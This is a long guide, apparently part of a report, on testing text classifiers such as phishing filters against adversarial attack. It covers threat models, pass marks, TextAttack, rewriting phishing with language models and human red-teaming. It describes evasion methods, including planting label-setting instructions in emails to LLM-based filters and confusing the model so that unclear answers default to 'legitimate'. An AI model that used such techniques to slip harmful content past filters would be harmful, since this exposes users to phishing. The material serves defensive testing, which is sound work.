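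ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) is about how to organise testing. It applies the general international standards for software testing to AI systems.

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for the European Standard EN 304 223. Both tell developers to test models before releasing them, and the organisations that run the systems to test before deployment, preferably with independent testers. This at least makes someone responsible for testing. The code also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer it. Pearce and Landers did roughly that kind of reverse-engineering with the spam scores in Proofpoint's email headers. Both documents are voluntary, although they use "shall" for their main provisions, which can be confusing. EN 304 223 is also not one of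 the harmonised standards under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.

The most practical of these documents is the AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on web security. It has separate test cases for applications, models, infrastructure and data, and one of the model test cases covers evasion attacks. A data scientist could start from it, but would still have to decide which texts to use, which changes to permit and how long to keep attacking.

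### Would regulation close the gap?

Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, in *Adversarial natural language processing* (2025), say a strong regulatory framework is essential and should include continuous adversarial testing. There is a good argument for this. Mink and colleagues found that data scientists mostly learn what their projects require. A legal duty to test would make someone find the time and money for it.

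But if nobody specifies the test, an organisation can meet a duty to be robust on paper only. *Article 15*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into a checklist. One yes/no item is whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions". A vendor could add random typing errors to 200 CVs, see accuracy fall from 95% to 94%, file the report and truthfully tick the box. It still wouldn't know whether applicants could fool the classifier by hiding a list of skills in white type. The checklist has a separate item on cybersecurity tests, but a vendor might try to satisfy that with an ordinary check of its servers and passwords.

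Requiring "adversarial testing" by name wouldn't be enough, because people can do it badly. Shaw and colleagues describe word-level attacks as keeping the overall meaning, but their example changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". This reverses the meaning, so a classifier that switches its label from positive to negative is right. A test built from such examples would count correct answers as failures.

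One remedy is to specify the test in the rules, for example by requiring at least 80% accuracy on an official set of 1,000 altered texts. Everyone would take the same test, buyers could compare products, and an inspector could check the result in an afternoon.

The usual objection to fixed tests is that they go stale and that vendors will train to them. There is good evidence for the first problem. The spam filters that Sultana and colleagues tested would have scored almost perfectly on a test made of fixed edits, but adaptive attacks often fooled them. Standards also take a long time to write. The Commission requested them in May 2023, a year before the release of GPT-4o, the model used for those adaptive attacks. The second problem arises because a vendor that has the 1,000 official texts can train its classifier to get nearly all of them right without making it much harder to fool with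 new ones. Keeping the texts secret would help, but a vendor that can retake the test often enough will still learn from its scores.

These objections are much stronger against a fixed set of texts than against a fixed procedure. A rule could require testers to write new texts each time, use the classifier's answers to improve them, and continue until they have made an agreed number of queries. The rule for financial firms similarly sets how often tests happen and how realistic they must be, but leaves the attack to the testers. Results then depend on the testers' skill, which makes them harder to compare and lets a company that wants a good result hire weak testers. Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often the more computing power the attacker uses, so the rule would have to set a minimum effort.

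Regulators could also use both, with the fixed set as a minimum requirement and the open attack as the main test of robustness. A classifier that fails on well-known attacks is weak, so a fixed set is an easy way to identify the worst products. A pass shows only that the classifier can handle old attacks, and a regulator that accepted it as proof of robustness would make the same mistake as companies that rely on clean accuracy.

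## What must be decided before testing starts?

Almost no law or standard specifies a robustness test for text classifiers, so an organisation has to decide for itself which classifiers to test, what kind of attacker to imitate and what result to accept. The same filter can look robust or weak depending on how many tries the attacker gets and which edits the test allows.

### Listing the classifiers

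The first step is to list every classifier in use. Some are easy to overlook, because a classifier can be a feature of software bought for another purpose, or a short prompt to a language model in someone's script. It's better to ask departments what text their software sorts, blocks or ranks before a person reads it, because asking whether they use AI will probably miss some classifiers.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* recommends drawing the path that data takes through each system, listing the parts on it, and assigning an owner or supplier to each part. For the phishing filter, the parts include the program that extracts the text from an email, the model, the decision threshold and the rules that act on the score. The list should include the current version of each part, because OWASP warns that changing any of them, even the threshold, can invalidate earlier test results.

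### Ranking them

Three questions are enough for a first ranking. Does anyone gain from a wrong label? Can that person influence the text? What does a wrong label cost? If the answer to either of the first two is no, the classifier goes near the bottom of the list, because nobody has both a reason and a way to attack it. The cost determines the order of the rest. An invented list for the company might look like this:

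| Classifier | Who gains from a wrong label? | Can they influence the text? | Cost of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing filter, built in-house | Criminals | Yes | Stolen passwords or money |
| CV screener, from a vendor | Applicants | Yes | A better candidate misses an interview |
| Chatbot reply checker, a prompted language model | Customers who want a forbidden reply | Indirectly, through what they type | Bad advice, perhaps a legal claim |
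| Complaint sorter, built in-house | Customers in a hurry | Yes | Usually a delay for others |
| Ticket router, built in-house | Nobody | – | A few minutes' delay |
| Archive sorter, built in-house | Nobody | – | A document is harder to find |

The first question can take some imagination to answer. OWASP gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. A patient who hoped to claim compensation from a restaurant might want a wrong diagnosis.

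For the second question, the company should ask whether a stranger can get a text to the classifier, because evasion doesn't require breaking into the network.

If two classifiers seem equally important, OWASP's list of factors that make an attack more likely can help decide which to test first. The list includes the number of potential attackers and their risk of getting caught. Both are reasons to test the phishing filter before the CV screener, because anyone with an email account can try to fool the filter anonymously, while job applicants have to give their names.

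### Writing the threat model

Each classifier near the top of the list needs a written threat model, which can fit on one page. It should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and query budget, and the changes the attacker can make to the text.

Testers have to define the attacker's goal as a specific wrong label. A phisher wants phishing emails to be labelled "legitimate", so the attack should start from phishing emails only. Legitimate emails flagged as phishing don't help a phisher, and a company that counted them as successful attacks would overestimate its risk from phishing.

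Experts disagree about how much knowledge to give the attacker. According to OWASP's *AI security testing*, testers can skip white-box attacks if the real attacker doesn't have full access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues value these attacks because they measure the worst case. OWASP's approach is better for deciding whether a filter passes, because a filter can be safe enough in practice even if someone with a copy of it could fool it easily. A white-box test is still a useful supplement because it shows how much the company depends on keeping its model secret.

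An attacker without access to the model may still build something similar. OWASP illustrates this with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester assumes nobody can steal the model, so they skip the white-box attack, and a black-box search finds nothing harmful. But the attacker in the threat model is experienced in machine learning and has several days. The tester therefore trains a stand-in model on a database of horse photographs and looks for images that fool it. Some of these also fool the real model, one of them harmfully, so the system fails the test. If the attacker in the threat model had been an amateur with one afternoon, the same system would have passed. Someone attacking the phishing filter could do much the same by downloading DistilBERT and training it on public collections of phishing emails.

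To set the query budget, the company has to find out how many emails a stranger can send before being blocked, and what the stranger can learn from each one. Outsiders rarely see a filter's output, but it can leak. For example, the sender can tell from an automatic out-of-office reply that the email arrived. Someone from the security team can check for such leaks by emailing the company from a private account. A budget of 1,000 queries copied from a research paper would probably be too large.

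Research papers often limit the permitted changes too strictly. Some allow an attack to change only 10% of the words, but a phisher can change all of them, as long as the email still persuades the employee to click on a working link. *A mixed-method approach to analyze the robustness of natural language processing classifiers*, a thesis from Ontario Tech University, proposes a threat-modelling system in which testers can adjust these limits for each classifier, and has people judge the altered texts. It describes a trade-off in which tighter limits produce better text but fewer successful attacks. A company that copies a strict limit may therefore overestimate how robust its classifier is.

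### What counts as the system?

Whether an email arrives depends on more than the model. A cleaning step may remove invisible characters before the model reads the text, and a separate check may block links with a bad reputation. A company rule may also let email from known suppliers skip the filter.

Suppose testers alter 100 phishing emails and 40 of them fool the model when it is tested alone. In the full system, the cleaning step undoes the changes in 15 of the 40 and the link check stops another 15, so only 10 reach an inbox. But if a phisher sends the emails from a supplier's hacked account, all 100 may get through because they bypass the model. Testing only the model would therefore overstate the risk from altered emails and miss the risk from hacked accounts.

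The pass mark should apply to everything from the point where the attacker's text enters to the action that follows, which for the filter is delivery or quarantine. OWASP asks testers to consider whether an altered input could get past the controls around the model, including human oversight. Recording the result for the model alone is still useful, because the company might later replace the link check, for instance, and would want to know how much it had relied on that check.

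Human reviewers are harder to account for. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts altered by the leading attacks of the time and concluded that these attacks were impractical where people check the text. The study covered word-based attacks, which often leave clumsy synonyms. Reviewers would probably find it harder to spot an email that a current language model has rewritten.

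The company should count reviewers as a safeguard only if they would see the altered text, and should test them under their normal workload. An analyst who checks the phishing filter's quarantine can release legitimate emails but never sees the phishing that the filter missed, which reaches only the targeted employee. A moderator who reads every post before publication could catch both the harmful posts a classifier missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

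### An owner, a budget and a pass mark

One named person should be responsible for the test. OWASP's *General controls* lists accountability for models among the responsibilities an organisation should assign. For the phishing filter, that person will need help from the data scientists and the security team, and a budget that covers their time. Someone also needs the authority to delay a release, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on releasing on time.

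The organisation should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people who want to release the classifier will be tempted to accept whatever it scored.

Under a strict OWASP rule, a system fails if testers find feasible altered inputs that would cause unacceptable harm. The rule could suit a classifier that looks for emergencies in a crisis service's chats, where one missed message could lead to a death. It wouldn't suit a phishing filter that already misses 12 unaltered phishing emails a day, since a thorough tester will almost certainly find an altered one that gets through. OWASP allows for such cases, noting that for some uses only a series of successful attacks would be unacceptable.

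The filter therefore needs a maximum attack success rate, which the company can work out from the number of extra phishing emails it is willing to tolerate:

extra emails per day = phishing caught per day × share that senders alter × attack success rate

The filter normally catches 988 phishing emails a day. Suppose senders alter a quarter of them, or 247, and the company can tolerate 10 extra phishing emails getting through a day. The highest acceptable attack success rate is then 10 / 247, or about 4%. With the invented costs from the earlier section on why organisations rarely test, those 10 emails a day would still cost the company $73,000 a year.

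The pass mark depends heavily on what share of emails senders alter, which nobody knows. If they alter only 5%, the acceptable rate rises to about 20%. The company should write down its assumption so that it can revise the pass mark when it has better evidence. It also has to state the query budget alongside the pass mark, because a filter that limits senders without feedback to a 4% success rate might do much worse against a sender who sees the filter's decision after every attempt.

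A filter that quarantined every email would pass this test. The company therefore needs a second limit, on false positives. It could require the new filter to quarantine no more legitimate emails than the current 333 a day.

Delaying a release can also do harm. If a new filter fails testing because attacks succeed 6% of the time, but they succeed 12% of the time against the old one, keeping the old filter leaves employees less safe. The plan should specify whether a version that fails can replace a worse one.

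### Classifiers from a vendor

Before testing a vendor's classifier, the company should get written permission. The contract may restrict security tests, and a vendor that receives hundreds of similar phishing emails may mistake the test for a real attack and suspend the account. The permission should cover the dates, the account, the number of messages and whom to call if something goes wrong. The best time to ask for a right to test is before signing the contract, when the company has the most bargaining power.

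The company should also ask what testing the vendor has already done. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* advises customers to get the provider's audit report or certification, check it for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise any concerns. A general security certificate may well say nothing about altered texts. Useful questions include:

- Which attacks did the vendor try, in which languages, and on which version of the model?
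- What could the attacker see, and how many tries did it get per text?
- What was the accuracy under attack, and what was the clean accuracy on the same texts?
- Can people outside the company see the classifier's scores, as they could with Proofpoint's email headers?
- How much notice will the vendor give before it changes the model?

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers* tells providers to carry out assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A vendor may update a spam filter many times a day, so the contract should define which changes are significant enough to need a new test.

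Vendors may refuse to answer questions about their security. OWASP notes that providers are typically not very open about their security measures, and says customers can accept the risk, add their own protection, or avoid the vendor. Even a vendor that tests thoroughly can't test everything, because the customer chooses the threshold and the list of trusted senders and, for a prompted language model, writes the prompt.

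### Guides to planning a test

*AdversNLP*, a 2023 workshop paper, is aimed at organisations that want to test language applications. It combines a guide to auditing them for threats, a set of customised attacks that extend TextAttack, and results reported as key performance indicators. These indicators are a good idea because the person who can delay a release may not know what an adversarial example is. The attacks are probably out of date, because they predate the adaptive rewriting that fooled GPT-4o.

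A more recent guide goes further into the choice of attacks. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a program that ranks possible attacks on a machine learning system. The system's owner answers 33 questions with one particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an outsider. For attacks on text, the calculation comes down to this:

risk score = 10 × feasibility × success rate in published studies × harm

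(The printed formula for harm gives a lower number when the harm is worse, which contradicts the explanation beside it and must be a mistake.) The program drops any attack that needs scores or internal details the attacker can't see.

Shapira and colleagues tried this on six real systems, one of which screens email for phishing, spam and other threats. The attacker was an outsider who could send emails and see whether they arrived. The highest-ranked attack, with a score of 7.48, was to keep sending variations of an email until one got through. The second, with a score of 6.87, was to prepare the email on a stand-in model trained on similar public data.

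That ranking is plausible, and three experts gave it 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But they had seen the program's answers before rating them, and the evaluation didn't check the ranking by attacking the systems. The scores also aren't suitable for deciding which classifier to test first, because Shapira and colleagues rescale feasibility within each system. The easiest attack on each system therefore always counts as fully feasible, however difficult it is. The experts also wanted a question about the number of queries, because monitoring may detect an attack that needs many. A company can use the questionnaire to think about its attackers, but it still has to set the query budget itself.

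NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which includes classifiers. The finished version will have a different name, because the project became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

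### A full plan and a light one

The company's ticket router reads employees' requests for IT help and sends each one to the hardware, software or accounts team. An employee who fooled it would only wait longer for help, so the router's test plan can be much shorter than the phishing filter's. The figures in both plans are invented.

| Decision | Phishing filter | Ticket router |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get phishing labelled legitimate | No attacker; the risk is accidents |
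| Attacker's knowledge | No scores or internals, but may guess that the model is DistilBERT | – |
| Query budget | 20 versions of each email, learning only whether each one arrived | – |
| Permitted changes | Any rewording or hidden text, if the email still works as phishing | Typing errors, abbreviations and missing words |
| System boundary | From the mail server to the inbox | From the request form to the team's queue |
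| Owner | Head of email security | Help-desk manager |
| Budget | $40,000 | Half a day |
| Pass mark | Attack success rate of at most 4%, and at most 333 legitimate emails quarantined a day | At most 5 of 100 misspelt requests go to a different team |
| Who can delay release | Chief information security officer | Help-desk manager |

The budget of 20 versions assumes that the company blocks a sender after about 20 suspicious emails. If phishers can easily switch to new addresses, the number should be higher.

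The router's test plan also depends on how the company uses the router. If the company adds an "urgent" label, employees will have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their requests are. If the help desk starts accepting requests by email from outside, strangers will be able to send text to the router. If the "accounts" label triggers an automatic password reset, a thief could gain a great deal from the right wording, and the router would need a full test even if its model had not changed.

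## How are the tests built and run?

A good test suite runs the cheapest tests first, because a filter that fails them should be fixed before anyone pays for harder ones. For the phishing filter, the order is templated emails, fixed changes to characters and formatting, automatic word substitution, rewriting by a language model, and finally people who try to get emails through by hand.

### Templated tests

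The cheapest tests check whether a classifier has the basic skills its job requires. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and a free program for writing them. It has three kinds of test:

- A minimum-functionality test is a set of simple examples whose correct labels are obvious.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same.
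- A directional test changes something that should move the score one way, or at least shouldn't move it the other way.

A template turns one idea into many examples. For the phishing filter, a minimum-functionality test could use "Your (service) account will close unless you (action) by (day)". Ten services, five actions and four days give 200 emails, and the filter should block them all. An invariance test could replace the recipient's or the bank's name. A directional test could add "Please reply with your password" to ordinary emails and check that no phishing score goes down.

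Ribeiro and colleagues tried such tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All three failed at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Adding a random link or user name to a tweet changed 10% to 25% of the results. The services may have improved since then. The tests also revealed problems that ordinary accuracy misses. A BERT model was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 85% of the templated ones with the negation at the end.

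The team behind Microsoft's service then spent about five hours with the researchers. They thought of roughly 30 tests, built about 20, and found many bugs they hadn't known about, although they already tested the service extensively. In a second study, 18 people had two hours each to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of skills to test, such as handling typos and negation, wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. Those who also had templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs. With only six people in each group the figures are rough, but most of the gain in bugs came from the list. A team can therefore get much of the benefit by writing down what its filter should be able to do, without installing CheckList.

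Ribeiro and colleagues state that CheckList isn't directly suitable for worst-case security problems, because it doesn't search for the most damaging change. They also counted an invariance test as failed only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. That tolerance makes sense for typing errors, but in an attack test any email that drops below the classification threshold counts as a failure, however small the drop.

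### Fixed changes to characters and formatting

The next tests copy tricks that real senders use. The tester takes, say, 100 phishing emails that the filter catches and makes several versions of each, such as one with invisible characters inside the important words, one with lookalike letters and one with hidden text. A program can run the set in minutes. Since the emails stay the same from one run to the next, any change in the results must come from the filter or something around it.

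The tester has to send these emails through the filter as complete messages, including their HTML. A spreadsheet of email texts lacks the formatting, so the tester can't use it to check whether the program that extracts the text handles hidden words. The tester should also add harmless versions of these tricks, such as the Scottish flag emoji or a separate layout for phones, to legitimate mail. Otherwise the team may make the filter block every email with a hidden character, including legitimate ones.

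A prompted language model needs a few extra tests. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 as phishing filters. The models could detect phishing with over 90% accuracy but were vulnerable to planted instructions, reworded text and emails in other languages. The fixed set should therefore include emails with a line that tells the model which label to give, and translations into every language that employees read. As Sultana and colleagues describe, a prompted model answers in words, which a program then converts to a label. Testers should check what happens when the answer fits neither label, for example because the model refuses to discuss the email. If the program treats every unclear answer as "legitimate", an attacker can get a phishing email through by confusing the model.

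Fixed tests can catch known tricks and bugs that return after an update, but not an attacker who adapts.

### Automatic word substitution

For search attacks like TextFooler, a team can use a ready-made library. TextAttack, by Morris and colleagues, is the better choice in late 2026. Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026, after a period when the library looked nearly abandoned. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, had recorded no change to TextAttack's code since July 2024 and counted 72 open issues. One release doesn't guarantee steady maintenance, and the developers still call the library an "alpha". The main alternative, which *OpenAttack* (2020) introduced with 12 attacks, is less well maintained. The last change Ecosyste.ms recorded for it was in July 2023, and RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* page, from 2025, also put the last change about two years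 earlier.

To attack its own filter with TextAttack, the company writes a short file that loads the model and returns its scores for a list of texts. A second file contains the emails and their labels. One command runs a chosen attack on a set number of these emails. Most of the ready-made attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong label. That is enough for the phishing filter if the second file contains only phishing emails, but not for a complaint sorter with five labels.

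Most of these attacks use the filter's scores, which the phisher in the company's threat model can't see. It is good news if the filter resists them, but a high success rate may exaggerate the danger. To get a fairer figure, the tester can run the attack on a stand-in model and send only the finished emails to the real filter.

The other problem is that attacks can produce nonsense. An example in TextAttack's documentation turns "the lord of the rings" into "the lordy of the piercings". Its developers also studied two synonym attacks and found that the changes often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to match people's judgements, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. They advise against comparing the ready-made attacks directly, since an attack may look stronger only because its constraints are looser.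 A phishing email can work despite bad grammar, so the company shouldn't reject a test email for that alone, but it should reject one that no longer tells the employee what to do.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* shows how a team might use the library alongside other tests. 

That 2025 paper tested its own phishing detectors with four TextAttack attacks and with phishing that ChatGPT and Llama wrote, so the tests covered small substitutions and completely new wording.

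### Rewriting by a language model

In the simplest rewriting test, a language model writes a new version of each phishing email. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o change the subject and body but keep the sender. They told it to ask for the same information as the original, greet the recipient by name, and leave out urgency, deadlines and sums of money. One original email threatened to block an email account within 24 hours. The researchers wrote their own version as an example of a good rewrite, which told "Kevin" that an upgrade was available and gave a link.

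The researchers sent the emails to test accounts protected by Gmail's filter and Proofpoint, and ran them through SpamAssassin, a free filter. Accuracy was about 96% to 97% on the original emails and 87% to 89% on versions rewritten by a model given three sample rewrites. Half of the collection was legitimate mail, so if the accuracy figures include it, the share of phishing caught fell by about twice as much as the accuracy. These filters and GPT-4o are now two years older, but the method is easy to copy.

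A test needs more than one rewriting model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors, five from research and five from industry, on public collections of phishing. They scored each detector on a measure where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53.

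Results also varied with the rewriting method and the model that did the rewriting. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 on emails from one method and 0.01 on those from another. With the method held constant, SecureNet scored 0.64 on emails rewritten by Llama and 0.19 on those rewritten by Claude. A company that tested SecureNet with Llama alone would have badly underestimated the risk. A reasonable minimum is two rewriting methods and two or three models, including at least one recent model.

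A stronger test lets a language-model agent learn from each failure. The agents that Bethany and colleagues used against fact-checkers succeeded more often with a record of all earlier attempts than with only the latest one, although the difference was often small (30% against 25% on one system and 40.3% against 39.6% on another). Within four tries, the attack had reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate, and the researchers expected tries beyond the tenth to add fewer than two percentage points. Each claim took 45 to 90 seconds, so one program could test 500 overnight.

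An agent that only has to get past the filter will eventually write a harmless email, so the test also has to check its rewrites. Bethany and colleagues used two measures of similarity, a language model that checked whether the rewrite kept the central claim, and another that checked whether the text was readable. They set the similarity limits using three people's ratings of 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. The raters agreed perfectly on readability but less well on meaning, with a score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers point out that these pairs didn't come from the actual attacks.

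For phishing, it is better to check whether the new email still gets the recipient to open the same link or hand over the same information than to measure how similar it is to the original. A language model can discard the obvious failures, but a person should read every email that gets through, since those determine the result.

### People who try to break the filter

A person can think of a new trick, whereas a program only makes the kinds of change that someone built into it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long people took to fool a classifier. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and the classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. Contractors then tried to write excerpts and continuations with an injury that the classifier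 would miss.

The contractors worked both with and without a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements in order of how much they lowered the score. A second language model had proposed these replacements to fit the sentence. The contractors could also edit the text freely.

The researchers attacked the original classifier and a version that had undergone adversarial training, or retraining on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Those examples came from unaided contractors, GPT-3 paraphrases of their texts, and contractors using the tool. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

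| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by more than a third, and adversarial training roughly doubled it. Ordinary testing would have shown almost none of this. Ziegler and colleagues ran the original classifier and three retrained versions on 100,033 new texts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. One of the four missed three of these, and the others missed two each. The researchers had set the thresholds so strictly that every version blocked about a quarter of the harmless texts.

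The contractors' work had to be checked, because labellers found an injury in only 46% of the training texts from the unaided round and in 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases. So when the researchers compared the finished classifiers, they had two other contractors confirm each injury, and a third decided if those two disagreed. Each day the attackers worked on a randomly chosen classifier without knowing which one it was, because they might otherwise have tried harder against a version they expected to be weak.

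The times are specific to these contractors. Many of their examples were borderline, especially against the retrained classifiers, and the researchers found clearer failures when they used the tool themselves. A more skilled attacker could therefore find clearer failures in the same 26 minutes. A company can use minutes per failure to compare two versions of its own filter if similar people attack both, but not to compare its filter with another company's.

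For the phishing filter, the best testers are probably security staff who read real phishing emails every day, plus one or two people who have never seen the filter's test results. They should be told only whether each email arrived, because the threat model allows no other feedback. A separate session with scores and word suggestions will find more failures to repair, but its results belong in a separate column because a phisher wouldn't have that help.

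### Sending tests through the whole pipeline

The tests so far can run on a copy of the model, which is fast and disturbs nobody. The most important result comes from sending real messages to a test mailbox with the same settings as an employee's. Like Afane and colleagues, the tester records whether each email lands in the inbox, the spam folder or quarantine.

The links and the sender's reputation can spoil such a test. Testers have to replace dangerous links with links to a harmless page, which the link check will let through because the page has no bad reputation. Running each email twice, once with the test page on the list of known bad sites and once without, covers both known and new phishing sites. The filter may also start to treat the test sender as suspicious after a few dozen suspicious emails. Testers can mix in unaltered phishing emails and ordinary mail from the same address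 to see whether the filter is reacting to the wording or the sender.

Prompted language models can give different answers to the same email. Afane and colleagues ran their tests of such models three times and used the majority answer. For a security test, it's better to record all three answers. If an email gets through one time in three, the majority answer is "blocked", but a phisher who sends it to three employees will reach one of them on average.

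Searching on a copy and sending only the successful emails through the pipeline saves time. But this misses attacks that depend on the pipeline's own weaknesses, so at least one rewriting attack should get its feedback from the real system.

### Budgets, logs and attacks that developers haven't seen

The query budget comes from the threat model, and the tester shouldn't change it partway through a test. *LBA* (2026) describes a label-only attack whose results on both short and long reviews kept improving as its query budget grew. A tester who allows a few extra tries because an email "almost worked" is testing against a stronger attacker than planned. For the phishing filter, the limit is 20 versions of each email. The program should check that a rewrite still works as phishing before sending it, because a real phisher wouldn't use up a try on one that doesn't.

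Fixing a separate budget for each email has a weakness, because a phisher who discovers that invoices get through more easily than parcel notices will use that knowledge on every later email. The agent should therefore carry what it has learned from one email to the next, and the tester should record the order of the emails.

The log should cover every attempt, including the failures. Each entry needs:

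- the original and altered texts, and the number of the attempt
- the attack, its settings and the language model that did the rewriting
- the versions of the filter, the threshold and the cleaning rules
- the filter's output and where the email ended up
- whether a person judged that the email still worked as phishing, and who judged it

Recording the number of each attempt is especially useful because, if the company later limits senders to five suspicious emails, it can count the successes from the first five tries without repeating the test. It can't work out what would have happened with 50 tries, though. The log contains phishing emails known to beat the filter, so only a few people should have access to it.

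Developers fix the failures they see, so if they see every test, the filter may improve on those tests and hardly at all on anything else. Results can differ widely between rewriting methods, as ScamLLM's scores of 0.57 on one and 0.01 on another show. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold back at least one rewriting method, one language model and a set of handwritten emails, and use them only on a version that is ready for release. Once the developers have studied the failures, the next release needs new held-back attacks.

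### When to repeat the tests

The templated and fixed tests use few enough resources to run after every change, including a change to the threshold. The word substitution and rewriting tests should run after each retraining. Testing by people can wait for major versions, or happen every few months if there are none.

Replaying old failures is useful, but the results are easy to misread. All the logged emails that got through beat the old filter, so almost any new version will look better on them. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of rewritten emails, but mostly different ones. If the company replaces the first with the second and replays the first's failures, the second will catch nearly all of them, although it is no more robust. Only a fresh attack on the new version gives a fair comparison. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the same problem by having contractors make new attacks on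 each of their classifiers.

If the company uses a vendor's filter, it may not know when the filter has changed. It can send the same 50 emails, some altered and some unaltered, to a test account every week and run the larger tests if the results shift noticeably. It should replace some of the 50 from time to time, because the filter may learn to recognise them.

### A first month for a small team

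The schedule below is for a data scientist who works on the test half-time and a security analyst who works on it one day a week. It assumes that the company has already written its threat model and set a pass mark. The time estimates are rough.

| Week | Data scientist, 2.5 days | Security analyst, 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the test mailbox and the log; writes ten templated tests and the fixed changes | Collects 200 recent phishing emails, makes their links harmless and lists tricks seen in real mail |
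| 2 | Runs two TextAttack attacks on a copy of the model and sends the successes through the pipeline | Judges which of the successful emails still work as phishing |
| 3 | Runs a rewriting agent with two language models, with 20 tries per email | Judges the successes and prepares a third language model and some handwritten emails in secret |
| 4 | Repeats the cheap tests and writes up the results | Runs the secret tests and spends the afternoon with two colleagues trying to get emails through by hand |

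The language models cost little. Bethany and colleagues paid at most 50 cents for ten tries, and at that rate 20 tries on each of 200 emails would cost about $200 per model. The analyst's time is the tighter limit, because a weaker filter lets through more emails for the analyst to read. If there are too many to read, a random sample of 100 will do for the first month.

A team with only one week should spend a day on templated and fixed tests and the rest on rewriting. It should skip word substitution, which is the most awkward attack to set up, produces the most nonsense, and barely affects some newer classifiers.

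## How should the results be measured?

Published success rates for TextFooler against BERT differ widely, even on the same collection of short film reviews. Figures from Jin and colleagues (2019) give 87%. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, report 72%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, also got 87% at first, but only 11% after they tightened the limits on how far the altered text could drift from the original meaning. The search method was the same each time, so an attack success rate means little unless the tester states what counted as a success.

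### What else the rate depends on

Results also vary with the attack and the kind of text. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran six attacks against BERT classifiers trained for security tasks, using only the label each classifier returned. On two collections of spam email, TextFooler succeeded on 0.2% and 0.1% of messages, and the best attack on each collection succeeded on 2.2% and 6.5%. On computer-generated fake reviews, the best attack succeeded on 97.2%. The low spam figures apply only to those six attacks. The rewriting attack that Sultana and colleagues later tried on GPT-4o, also using only labels, got about half of the spam messages through.

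The query budget can change which attack looks strongest. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) compares attacks on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, several other attacks fooled the classifier more often than RL-ATTACK, but they used 1,000 queries per text, while RL-ATTACK needed 13 to 16 on average. A sender who gets 20 tries at the phishing filter would do better with RL-ATTACK, despite its lower score.

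Lowering the decision threshold makes the same model harder to evade, so to compare two versions of a filter fairly, the company should first set each threshold so that both quarantine the same share of legitimate mail.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Its main example is jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to produce something it should refuse), but the same problem affects classifiers. The company can't compare its 30% with a vendor's 10% unless both tests used similar emails, the same attacks and budget, and the same rule for what counts as a success.

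### Does the altered text keep its label?

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether an attack's changes had preserved a review's meaning. The researchers proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and an older attack's averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which no longer praises the film.

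The stricter version of the attack required closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and it rejected any change that added a grammatical error. On five datasets, its success rates were between 5% and 15%, compared with 85% to 95% for the original attack. The synonym rule had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on short film reviews from 11% to 53%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point.

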